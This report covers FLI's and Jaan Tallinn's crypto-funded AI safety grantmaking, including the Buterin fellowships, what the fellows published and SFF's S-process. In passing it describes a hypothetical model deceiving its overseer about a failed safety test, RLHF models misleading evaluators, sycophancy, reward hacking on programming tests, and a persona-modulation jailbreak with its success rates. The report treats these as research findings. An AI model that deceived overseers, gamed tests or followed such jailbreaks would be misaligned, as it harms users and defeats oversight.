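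FLI's grants fund both research and advocacy, so spending on the two is difficult to separate. Its largest grant in 2024 was $2.47 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for a mixture of projects, according to Siviq. These included Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; and university research on the effects of nuclear war. FLI also gave $1.5 million in general support to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risk.

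Only one of the named grants, $365,000 for collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, clearly supported university research on AI existential safety. It was about 2% of FLI's spending that year. A grant for university research on nuclear war was larger, at $619,861. FLI also paid for conservation projects, so it had not entirely dropped the broad plan it showed Buterin in 2021.

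FLI also pays for research through contracts. Its largest contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, which received $1.45 million for research and development on securing the hardware that AI runs on. Together with the Berkeley grant, this brings spending on technical AI work to about $1.8 million, or 10% of total spending. Advertising and lobbying fees came to $2.1 million, or 12%. FLI also paid $1.1 million to a communications firm and $439,000 to a law firm for strategy and lobbying advice, but the $2.1 million may already include some of that.

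That leaves most of the budget unclassified, including salaries, events, and grants that mixed several purposes. FLI's accounts may also understate its research funding. None of its 2024 grants to American organisations is described as funding the Buterin fellowships, so FLI may have paid for them another way, such as through a donor-advised fund.

Both grants and publicity grew quickly in 2025. The 2024 figures here are from the Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* and its tax return:

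| Spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | $7.3 million | $26.7 million |
| Marketing and communications | $1.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Payroll | $3.6 million | $5.0 million |
| Legal and professional services | $2.0 million | $4.4 million |
| Total, including other costs | $17.4 million | $46.2 million |

The 2025 total includes $17.6 million for programmes other than grants, a third of which paid for marketing and communications. The marketing budget tripled in a year, but grants grew even faster, rising from 42% to 58% of all spending. The 2025 audit does not list the recipients, so it is unclear whether FLI was moving back towards research while it expanded its campaigns. In 2024, the "charitable organisations" that received grants included campaigners and journalists as well as scientists.

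FLI's campaigning grew again in 2026. It had brought about 90 leaders from across the political spectrum to a private meeting in New Orleans, where they learned who else was attending only when they arrived. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) reported that the meeting led to "Protect What's Human", a campaign with an $8 million advertising budget and a declaration signed by more than 700 public figures. That budget was larger than FLI's total spending on marketing and communications in 2025.

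### Buterin's objections

On 13 March 2026, Buterin wrote on X that his gift did not mean he agreed with FLI's present approach. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes the post at length. Buterin wrote that FLI had shifted its main method since 2021 from the broad plan it had shown him to cultural and political action. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before making them public.

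By his account, FLI justified the shift by saying that the situation had changed since 2021. It argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was approaching quickly, that the companies building it had large lobbying budgets, and that an organisation that only paid for research would leave those companies unopposed in politics.

Buterin replied that political campaigns backed by large sums can easily go wrong. He wrote that they may provoke a backlash and may "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* quotes this passage at the greatest length.

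His main example was protection against engineered diseases. As Buterin described it, FLI's primary approach was to build safeguards into AI models and the machines that make genetic material, so that they refuse dangerous requests. He considered this fragile because users can get around a model's refusals with carefully worded prompts or further training. Anyone who depends on such safeguards then has a reason to ban models that the public can download and modify. He feared the next step would be to help one trusted company dominate the world and stop everyone else from catching up.

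The first part of the argument is strong for downloadable models, because a developer cannot stop people from retraining a copy on their own computers. The later steps are less certain. A government could restrict a few especially dangerous models, or require checks on orders for genetic material, without giving one company control of the industry. Buterin claimed that relying entirely on such safeguards can lead to that kind of control, but he did not accuse FLI of wanting it.

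His more general objection to regulation was that governments restricting a dangerous technology usually exempt their own national security agencies, which may be among the main sources of the danger. He gave leaks from government laboratories as an example. Such rules could leave the riskiest work unrestricted while concentrating the technology in fewer hands.

Buterin preferred to fund defences that work whether or not everyone follows the rules. He said he had recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and systems for privacy and cybersecurity. FLI's reported reasoning suggests a weakness in this approach: defensive technology may not be ready if very capable AI arrives within a few years. A political limit on development could then be the only way to get more time, but it may not provide that time if it does not bind governments or is easy to evade.

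Buterin still welcomed the declaration FLI had supported that month because it brought together conservatives, progressives and libertarians and had backing in America, Europe and China. He also praised FLI's research on how to keep AI from concentrating power, a concern close to his own about FLI's campaigns.

FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's questions about the dispute. On its *Finances* page, it describes the 2021 donation as unconditional and says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Its board and staff set its policy positions, and Tallinn, a board member since FLI began, is the only donor it names as having influence.

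Buterin's reported remarks are consistent with this. He complained that FLI had departed from a plan it had presented to him, not that it had broken a condition of the gift. Musk's 2015 gift and the MKR gift to MIRI both came with spending schedules. If Buterin had set terms, such as reserving half of the proceeds for research, he could have done more than object in a public post.

Buterin had little reason to negotiate such terms in May 2021. He was trying to get rid of the tokens before their price collapsed, and a gift of the size he expected would have paid for a few years of the work in FLI's plan. FLI sold the tokens so well that it could also afford a permanent political operation. By the time Buterin objected, most of his gift had been out of his control for years.

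## The Buterin fellowships and what they counted as AI existential safety

In June 2021, a few weeks after Buterin's gift, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a $25 million grant programme and thanked him and the Shiba Inu community for making it possible. That was less than 5% of what the tokens eventually brought in. FLI planned "Shiba Inu Grants" for projects and Buterin Fellowships for people, both paid in dollars.

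Through the programme, FLI invited work on AI, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, institutions that help countries cooperate, and hopeful visions of the long-term future. Its early ideas for the fellowships ranged from summer programmes for high school students to three-year posts for computer scientists. That autumn it opened two fellowships solely for AI existential safety, one for doctoral students and one for postdoctoral researchers.

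### Terms and selection

A doctoral fellow receives tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year and $10,000 a year for costs such as travel and computing, according to Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*. A postdoctoral fellow receives $80,000 a year and up to $10,000 for research costs. The postdoctoral award lasts three years, but FLI renews it each year only if the fellow's progress report is satisfactory. These amounts apply in the United States, Britain and Canada, and FLI adjusts them to local conditions elsewhere. The stipends were unchanged in the round that closed in the winter of 2025–26.

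Fellows can use the money at a university of their choice, and Gilgallon (2021) announced in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* that FLI would set no geographic limits. Postdoctoral applicants need a mentor at the host university, usually a professor, who must promise in writing to support their existential safety research, according to Harvard FAS's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, a funding notice for the university's researchers. This requirement favours universities where some professor already takes the subject seriously.

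Almost 100 people applied in the first round. An outside panel of 25 academics chose eight doctoral fellows and one postdoctoral fellow.

A volunteer who reviewed doctoral applications in a later round wrote in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential* that most were outstanding and that most came from a handful of universities. The reviewer concluded that FLI could expand the programme without lowering its standards. The concentration of applications in a few universities also fits the worry that fellowships in this field recruit from a narrow network. Chen and Jin, two fellows from the first class, advertised the next round on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already knew the field.

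### FLI's definition, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote a definition of AI existential safety research to decide who is eligible for the fellowships. The version on its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page has two parts and a list of work that does not automatically qualify.

The first part covers research on the danger itself. A student may analyse "the most probable ways" in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or which kinds of research could make one less likely. A paper qualifies if it sets out a group of technical problems and argues that solving them would reduce the risk, or if it argues that an existing group of problems is misguided. FLI can therefore fund critics of the field's established agendas. A student may also identify a property of AI systems that makes catastrophe much more or less likely and find a way to measure it, perhaps by testing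 whether a model tries to copy itself to another computer.

The second part covers technical research that could, if it worked, help reduce existential risk from highly impactful AI "to extremely low levels". The words "if it worked" leave room for long shots. The target is demanding, although a project only has to help reach it. FLI gives these examples:

- Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and verification checks whether a system meets a precise specification. Both count to the extent that they help predict whether a system could cause a catastrophe in situations unlike those it met in training. A tool that only explains why a model misreads handwritten digits would not be enough.
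- Researchers may look for ways to give AI systems objectives that do not reward dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving human overseers or amassing resources.
- They may develop mathematical models of advanced AI, as far as these help predict or prevent catastrophes. Agent foundations, MIRI's old speciality, fits here.
- They may protect advanced AI systems from cyberattacks that would tamper with them.
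- They may solve problems that research under the first part has identified as important, or build benchmarks (standard tests) that help others work on them.

The last example is the broadest. Once someone has argued persuasively that a problem matters for existential risk, a student can qualify by working on it without repeating the argument.

Two kinds of work do not qualify on their own. The first is preventing harms less severe than an existential catastrophe, such as collisions between self-driving cars or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending. FLI calls this work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. The second is making AI more capable in general, for instance by improving image-generation models or building agents that act well on partial information. Either kind can qualify as part of "a coherent plan" to generalise the work and use it to minimise existential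 risk.

Because of that exception, a project's topic alone does not determine whether it is eligible. A paper on making image classifiers robust to unusual inputs is excluded by default, but it can qualify if its author explains how the method would help with far more capable systems. Reviewers then have to judge whether the explanation describes a real plan or was added only for the application, a difficulty that Open Philanthropy had already noticed in the 2015 grants.

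The definition also leaves little room for research on laws and institutions, because its second part covers only technical work. In 2024 FLI opened a separate doctoral fellowship on AI governance in the United States and China.

### Two invented proposals

Suppose a student wants to know whether a lie detector for language models would work on a model with its own reason to lie. She instructs a model to make thousands of true and false statements, and trains a simple classifier to use the model's internal activity to tell them apart. She then puts the model in a new situation, where it earns a reward for hiding a failed safety test from its overseer, and measures how many of its lies the classifier catches.

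This proposal passes because it is interpretability research that tests whether a finding from one situation holds in a very different one. Deceiving overseers is also one of FLI's examples of dangerous behaviour. The project would be useful even if the detector failed, because developers would learn not to rely on it.

Another student wants software that predicts reoffending to be equally accurate for Black and white defendants. He plans to give some court records more weight in training and compare the software's errors for the two groups. The work might help defendants within a year or two, long before the lie detector helps anyone. It still doesn't count as AI existential safety, because the harm is not existential and he has no plan for applying the method to existential risk.

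He might rescue the proposal by asking more generally whether correcting a system's behaviour for the groups developers have checked also corrects it for groups they have not checked. He would then need to show how the same test could reveal hidden failures in advanced AI. Just calling fairness a form of alignment would not be enough. The experiment on court records would hardly change, and two careful reviewers might disagree about whether the new proposal qualified.

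### Who received the fellowships

FLI has named 17 doctoral and four postdoctoral fellows:

| Class | Doctoral fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Usman Anwar (Cambridge), Stephen Casper (MIT), Xin Cynthia Chen (ETH Zurich), Zhijing Jin (Max Planck Institute), Erik Jenner, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan and Johannes Treutlein (all Berkeley) | Nisan Stiennon (Berkeley) |
| 2023 | Yawen Duan (Cambridge), Caspar Oesterheld (Carnegie Mellon), Kayo Yin (Berkeley) | Peter Park (MIT) |
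| 2024 | Luke Bailey (Stanford), Angira Sharma (Oxford) | Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Nandi Schoots (Oxford) |
| 2025 | Samyak Jain (Berkeley), Jared Moore (Stanford) | – |
| 2026 | Lisa Thiergart (Oxford), Joie Zhang (Washington) | – |

The Future of Life Institute named Duan as a 2023 fellow in its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) but now lists Duan in the class of 2026 at Oxford, perhaps after a delayed start. Thiergart is presumably MIRI's former research manager.

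Berkeley hosted seven of the 21 fellows, which supports the reviewer's remark about a handful of universities. FLI did not take the reviewer's advice to expand. It announced nine fellows in the first class and never more than four in a year after that.

### What the fellows published

FLI's page for the doctoral fellowships lists 15 papers. Only five of the 17 doctoral fellows have papers on it, and 11 of the papers come from the lab that Jin now leads as an assistant professor in Toronto. The list is therefore a poor measure of total output, but it does give some idea of the subjects. Sorted mainly by title, the papers fall into these groups:

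| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Getting models to produce harmful output, or preventing it | 5 |
| Moral and political judgements of language models | 3 |
| Surveys of alignment and training methods | 2 |
| Interpretability | 2 |
| Cooperation between AI agents | 2 |
| How countries moderate online content | 1 |

The papers on political bias, human rights and content moderation resemble work that FLI's definition excludes by default. FLI lists them under the heading "AI Safety Papers", without the word "existential". FLI seems to have applied its definition when it chose fellows and then let them follow their interests. Some of the later papers from Jin's lab may also have had other funding.

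Three fellows, Casper, Chen and Anwar, helped write *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey with roughly 30 authors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was then the main method for turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

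The survey reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted the problems by the stage at which they arise. People may give poor feedback because they are careless, biased or unable to judge a difficult answer. The second model may learn to score answers wrongly even from good feedback, and one score cannot represent people who disagree. The model in training may then learn to give answers that score well but are not good. The survey separated problems that better versions of the method might solve from fundamental ones, for which developers would need other safeguards. It also proposed that companies disclose how they use the method so that outsiders can check it.

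Later evidence supported several of these warnings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. After training on human feedback, the model convinced people more often but did not answer more accurately. On a set of reading questions, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24%. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

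Developers have since relied less on human ratings for mathematics and programming, where they can reward a model when an automatic check confirms its answer. This spares people from judging difficult answers themselves, but in 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems.

Casper was also an author of *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), which tested a way around models' refusals by having one AI model write prompts that would make another adopt a character likely to help with a harmful request. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 42.5% of the time with these prompts, compared with 0.23% without them. The prompts also worked on Claude 2 (61%) and Vicuna (36%), although the researchers had not designed them for those models. All three models are now obsolete, but the result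 mattered for safety testing at the time because it showed that an attacker could automate much of the work and reuse the prompts against other companies' products.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Jin and colleagues, belongs to cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together for mutual benefit. In one of its simulations, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches and talk to one another, and then the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the agents take 50 tons in total, the lake refills and they can do the same next month. If they take much more, the stock shrinks until it collapses.

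Most of the language models the researchers tested emptied the lake or one of two similar shared resources. Even the best model kept the resource from running out for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and worse when they could not talk to each other. A later paper from Jin's lab found that models trained to reason at length often contributed less to a common pot than older models did. Whether such games count as existential safety research under FLI's definition depends on the argument connecting them to a catastrophe.

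### What the programme cost

FLI does not publish the total cost of the fellowships, but its terms allow a rough estimate. The main uncertainty is tuition, which differs greatly between American private universities and European public ones. If tuition and fees are $30,000 a year, a doctoral fellow costs $80,000 a year, or $400,000 over five years. A postdoctoral fellow costs $270,000 over three years.

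FLI did not pay all of this. Five of the eight doctoral fellows of 2022 also won fellowships from Open Philanthropy, and the two funders split the cost equally, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The estimates below subtract that half and assume that every fellow stays for the full term:

| Tuition and fees per year | Cost of one doctorate | FLI's cost for all 21 fellows | Share of the $547 million realised |
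|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $300,000 | $5.4 million | 1.0% |
| $30,000 | $400,000 | $6.9 million | 1.3% |
| $60,000 | $550,000 | $9.1 million | 1.7% |

The true figure may be near the bottom of this range or below it. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $230,000 to $290,000 per student for its own classes of 2019 to 2021, probably in part because some students had already started their doctorates. At those rates, FLI's total would be $4.4 million to $5.3 million. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which runs the fellowships with FLI, may also pay a share.

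The fellowships account for just over a quarter of the $25 million programme on the middle estimate. They cost less than FLI spent on marketing and communications in 2024 and 2025 combined.

### FLI's other research grants

University researchers could have received much more through the project grants that FLI announced in 2021. FLI had held open competitions for technical AI safety projects in 2015 and 2018, but its *Grantmaking work* page lists no similar competition since the gift. Most of the research competitions it does list were about other subjects, such as the effects of nuclear war (ten grants) and how to stop AI from concentrating power (13 grants).

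None of the grants that the Future of Life Institute highlights for 2021 and 2022 was for technical AI safety. The largest university grant in its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) was $1 million to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The grant paid for a five-year post for the centre's new director, Matthew Connelly. The centre said it could not have recruited him without the money, which is unusually clear evidence of a grant's effect, although the centre studies volcanoes and climate change as well as AI.

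In 2023 FLI reported 16 institutional grants worth $8.6 million. About $4.6 million of this supported technical AI safety, but most went to independent nonprofits:

- FAR AI received $1,858,000 to develop neglected research agendas, including projects too large for academic groups to lead.
- The Alignment Research Center received $1,401,000 for the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, which later became METR.
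- Redwood Research received $500,000 for theoretical and applied alignment research.
- Ought received $358,000 for work on using language models to help people reason.

The grant that most clearly supported technical work by a university group was $481,000 for a nonprofit's collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Berkeley received $600,000 to train graduate students in AI policy, and the University of Chicago received $380,000 for fellowships and courses on existential risk.

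The next competitions offered much smaller sums. In 2024 FLI gave $240,000 to 16 projects (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Ten studied how AI might affect poverty, health, energy and climate goals, and six designed international institutions to govern advanced AI. The ten development grants were $15,000 each (Future of Life Institute, *2024 Annual Report*, 2026), about a tenth of the average project grant in 2015 and enough to fund a paper but not a doctorate. More than 100 people or teams applied for these ten grants, most of them from poorer countries, so FLI reached researchers far from Berkeley and Oxford.

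In 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also supported Anton Korinek's research at the University of Virginia on the economics of transformative AI. Most of the grants on FLI's *2025 Grants* page went to groups working on policy, media, religion or family life. The fellowships remained the most direct way for a young computer scientist at a university to benefit from Buterin's gift.

### Would the fellows have done this work anyway?

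The eligibility rules make it unlikely that the fellowships led students to make large changes of topic. New doctoral students had to be planning to work on AI existential safety already. Students partway through a doctorate could apply only if they would otherwise lack funding for such work, so the fellowship was more likely to make a difference for them. FLI had to rely partly on applicants' own accounts, since it could not observe what funding they would have found without the award.

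Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein, all in the first class of fellows, had also won Open Philanthropy's fellowship, so they would probably have had full funding without FLI. In their cases the crypto money mostly reduced what Open Philanthropy had to spend. If each doctorate cost $400,000, FLI saved Open Philanthropy $1 million, enough to support two or three more students. Any effect on the field came from how Open Philanthropy used the savings.

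Several of the five had also worked in the field before. Jenner had worked on learning human preferences at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Chen had interned there. Treutlein was already studying whether a model's objectives stay the same in new situations.

Jin's stated focus in 2022 was language technology for social good and its connection with the study of cause and effect. Open Philanthropy described the same interests in terms of AI alignment, and her lab later published many papers on AI safety. The fellowships may have drawn her further into the field. But one of the papers on FLI's list appeared at NeurIPS 2022, which took submissions that May, before the fellowship could have paid for much of the research.

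Other fellows made similar changes. Anwar and Chen first planned to work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, but by 2023 both were writing about training language models. Much of the field made the same change at that time.

There may be a stronger case that the fellowship made a difference for Stiennon, the first postdoctoral fellow, who studied agent foundations at Berkeley. He had earlier led an influential OpenAI paper on using human feedback to train a model to summarise text, so companies would have paid for his skills. Few companies or ordinary university grants would pay for work on agent foundations. The fellowship may have let him afford to do it, but he could also have found money from another funder in the effective altruism movement.

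So few people won fellowships that even comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed selection would reveal only a large effect. Counting how many unsuccessful finalists stayed in the field would still help. On present evidence, the fellowships mostly supported people who already wanted to do this work, and FLI probably made the biggest difference for those without another offer.

### The condition on industry jobs

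FLI later added a condition about what fellows do after the fellowship, and by the round that closed in the winter of 2025–26, every new fellow had to accept it. Jones did not mention the condition when describing the first round's terms, so the class of 2022 probably never agreed to it.

The condition applies to companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI beyond human ability, and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A fellow who takes a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship must give half of their pre-tax pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity acceptable to both the fellow and FLI. The text sets no end date for the donations.

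For example, a company might hire a former fellow a year after her doctorate for $300,000 in salary and $200,000 in stock. She would owe $250,000 a year, and within two years she would have given away more than the middle estimate of the fellowship's cost.

FLI gives two reasons for this policy. It wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest, and it believes that joining one of these companies does humanity more harm than good, even on a safety team. Fellows must confirm that they know of this belief, but they need not share it. Consistent with this policy, FLI itself refuses donations from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

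A doctoral student who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason to avoid publishing embarrassing results about its models. The condition weakens that motive by making the job worth less, but doesn't remove it, because half of the pay in the example is still three times a postdoctoral fellow's stipend.

FLI's view of safety teams is much easier to dispute. These teams can study the most advanced models before release and may be able to change how a company trains them, which outside academics can rarely do. If the most worried researchers stay away, the companies will hire people who worry less. FLI might answer that good safety staff help a company present its race as responsible, but it does not make this argument when it states the condition. It also evidently expects companies to do more than support modest rules, since Anthropic is on the list even though it endorsed a California law in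 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

The condition may also affect who applies. A student whose research fits FLI's definition might still not apply if they think safety work inside companies is valuable. FLI would then be selecting fellows partly for their views on companies and regulation.

Employees of private companies often cannot sell or give away their stock options when they receive them, and FLI's text does not cover this case. Because a fellow must agree on a charity with FLI, FLI also gains some influence over money the fellow earned elsewhere. Buterin attached no conditions to his gift to FLI, so the fellows it funds now accept a stricter obligation than FLI did.

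### The pause in 2026

The Future of Life Institute did not accept applications for its fellowships in autumn 2026. On its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page, it says it is reflecting on the programme and reassessing its direction, and it gives no date for reopening. It also says it is proud of the fellows' research and careers.

Lack of money is an unlikely reason. Three new doctoral fellows would cost about $1.2 million over five years on the middle estimate, less than 5% of the grants FLI made in 2025 alone. The condition on industry jobs may have put off good applicants, or FLI may have decided that a five-year doctorate is too slow if very capable AI arrives soon. Both explanations are guesses. FLI's notice is about new applications and mentions no change for current fellows, but students who hope to start a doctorate in 2027 have to look for other funding.

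## Jaan Tallinn's giving and the pledge tied to the price of ether

Jaan Tallinn has funded research and advocacy on AI risk year after year, whereas Buterin's money reached FLI in a single gift. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create the internet calling service Skype, has sat on FLI's board since it began. He pledged to give a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024, tied to the price of ether. He makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where a panel of evaluators helps him divide the money among applicants.

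### A fortune from Skype, crypto and AI companies

Tallinn invested his Skype money in other European technology companies, including DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. According to Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, the DeepMind investment first made him worry about superhuman AI. By 2020, he told Kahn, he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency.

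In January 2018, Jaan Tallinn gave 350 ether, then worth about $434,000, to Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. In March 2020 he gave it 50 Bitcoin, then worth about $316,000. He gave tokens instead of cash to avoid capital gains tax. Faculty used the gift to hire safety researchers, who worked on making current AI systems fair, private, robust and explainable. Tallinn argued that tools for understanding today's systems might also make it safer to deploy something smarter than people. Faculty sold some of the ether but kept most of the tokens.

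Tallinn also owns part of Anthropic. Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021, when the company was looking for its first investors. The stake has since made Tallinn a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. The listing made enormous fortunes for the company's founders, early employees and investors, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

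The share of Tallinn's wealth still in crypto is not publicly known. If his Anthropic shares are now worth more than his tokens, his latest grants may owe more to the AI boom than to any rise in ether. That would be awkward, because FLI requires its newer fellows to give away half their pay if they soon join Anthropic, while Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board, has profited from the company.

### The pledge

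In Tallinn (2020), *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, he made a concrete commitment for the five years from 2020 to 2024:

minimum giving for the year = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether that year

Tallinn measures his giving in "endpoint grants", which go to organisations that do the work themselves rather than pass the money on. In 2024 the lowest price of ether was $2,100, so he owed $42 million. He reported giving $51 million, plus $2 million for administration and grantmaking software, in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025). For 2021 he owed $14.4 million and gave $22 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022). Up to $1.9 million of that $22 million went to intermediaries, but the rest was still well above the minimum.

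The table shows the pledge alongside the grant round totals from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Prices marked "about" are rough market lows.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Minimum under the pledge | SFF grant rounds | Tallinn's reported endpoint grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $100 | about $2 million | $5.4 million | – |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $19.4 million | $22 million |
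| 2022 | about $1,000 | about $20 million | $18.1 million | – |
| 2023 | about $1,200 | about $24 million | $42.3 million | – |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42 million | $24.0 million | $51 million |

The SFF column is only a rough guide to Tallinn's own giving. It can include money from other funders, it leaves out grants he made elsewhere, and SFF may pay a grant the year after announcing it.

Using the year's lowest price makes the commitment much smaller than it sounds. Ether reached about $4,800 in November 2021, when 20,000 ether were worth $96 million, but the pledge required only 15% of that. The promise was also safe for anyone who owned 20,000 ether, because selling them on any day of the year would raise at least the amount owed, before taxes and selling costs.

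Charities can plan little around the pledge within a single year, because the minimum can fall until the last day of December but cannot rise. At the start of 2022 ether cost about $3,700, so the pledge for that year could have reached $74 million. By June a crash had cut it to about $20 million, and a recovery in the autumn would not have raised it.

The lowest price was, however, a steadier basis from year to year than the alternatives. It was unaffected by the 2021 peak, so the minimum rose in every year of the pledge, even though ether lost about two thirds of its value during 2022. If Tallinn had used year-end prices, the commitment would have dropped from about $74 million for 2021 to $24 million for 2022. The yearly rise was partly luck, since a longer slump would have pulled down the lowest price too.

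Tallinn's grants did not follow the ether price closely. SFF's rounds shrank by only 7% in 2022. In 2023 they more than doubled, while ether was still far below its peak and many groups were looking for money after the crypto exchange FTX failed. He gave well over the pledged minimum in both years for which the table has his full total, so the pledge seems to have guaranteed a minimum without determining how much he gave.

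At times Tallinn worried more about how to spend the money than about having enough. In April 2022, before the worst of that year's crash, he wrote that SFF's usual process could not handle the amount he would owe if ether held its price.

Tallinn's pledge ended with 2024. When a reader asked him in 2025 whether he had a plan for giving away his fortune before advanced AI arrives, Tallinn (2025) replied that he had none because he was quite uncertain when it would arrive. He had already promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. SFF ultimately recommended $34.3 million in grants in that round, more than FLI granted in the whole year.

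### How the S-process divides the money

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The steps below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its instructions for the 2026 round:

1. A charity, company or university lab fills in one form. The form also requests a speculation grant, a payment that can arrive within about a month. "Speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser selects, decide on these requests. A speculation grant guarantees the applicant a place in the main round.
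2. Evaluators called recommenders study the applications. Each states how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, and how that value changes as the grant grows. The first $100,000 might save a lab from closing, while the fifth might only buy better computers.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers.
4. Tallinn values the recommenders in a similar way. He states how much he wants each of them to direct another dollar of his money.
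5. Software combines the two sets of numbers and simulates many ways of dividing the budget. Tallinn can then adjust the final amounts.

Suppose Tallinn has $300,000 to give and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. Three groups have applied. The recommenders score the value of each $100,000 as follows:

| Applicant | Ana: first $100,000 | Ana: next $100,000 | Ben: first $100,000 | Ben: next $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
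| University interpretability lab | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations group | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Policy institute | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Tallinn scores the recommenders too. He values letting Ana direct $100,000 at 10, and letting her direct another $100,000 at 8. The corresponding values for Ben are 9 and 5. The three highest values are 10, 9 and 8, so Ana directs $200,000 and Ben directs $100,000.

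Ana's first $100,000 goes to the university lab, and Ben's goes to the agent foundations group. Ana scores a second payment to the lab at 6 and a first payment to the policy institute at 7, so her next $100,000 goes to the institute, and each group ends up with $100,000.

A committee that averaged the scores would choose differently. The lab's first payment averages 7.5 and its second averages 5, while the policy institute's first payment averages 5.5. All three averages are higher than the 4.5 for agent foundations, so the lab would get $200,000 and Ben's favourite would get nothing.

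If Tallinn trusted Ben more and raised the value of Ben's second $100,000 from 5 to 8.5, Ben would direct $200,000 and give it all to agent foundations. The policy institute would lose its entire grant, even though neither recommender had changed their mind about it. Real rounds have dozens of applicants and finer steps, but Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders affects the grants in the same way.

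In 2025, SFF added a simulated recommender that used the mean of everyone's scores. It directed $3.6 million, about a tenth of the total.

Speculators have more freedom. In January 2022 Tallinn gave the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson $200,000 to hand out. Aaronson wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that he could give it to charities in any way he saw fit, ideally for something connected with the survival and flourishing of civilisation. This is a form of regranting, because Tallinn chose the person and left the choice of charities to him. By the time SFF announced its 2025 recommendations, speculators had already paid out more than $6 million of the total. If a speculation grant is larger than the panel's recommendation, the applicant keeps the larger sum. The Center for AI Safety, for example, received $433,911 early, though the full process recommended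 only $289,000.

### What reached universities

Tallinn's best-known contribution to academic research is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which he founded in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. *TIME* mentioned his role in founding and funding the centre and FLI when it named him to its 2026 list of leading philanthropists (Estonian World, *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, 2026). Ether launched in 2015, so the wealth behind his later pledge cannot have funded the centre's founding. The centre received crypto money later, through the grant from FLI.

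Through SFF, universities get only a small part of Tallinn's money. In the 2025 round, five recommended grants went to groups at universities or closely linked to them:

| Group | Grant | Part directed by Fairness Track recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $719,000 | $43,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | $154,000 |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | $170,000 | $170,000 |
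| Collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $141,000 | $141,000 |
| Toronto NLP Group for AI Safety, University of Toronto | $101,000 | $17,000 |

These grants total $1.44 million, or 4% of the round. All are for general support, so the groups can choose their own projects. Most of the money was for work on policy and governance. The Toronto group studies language technology, and Wang's lab works on fairness, which FLI's fellowship rules exclude by default.

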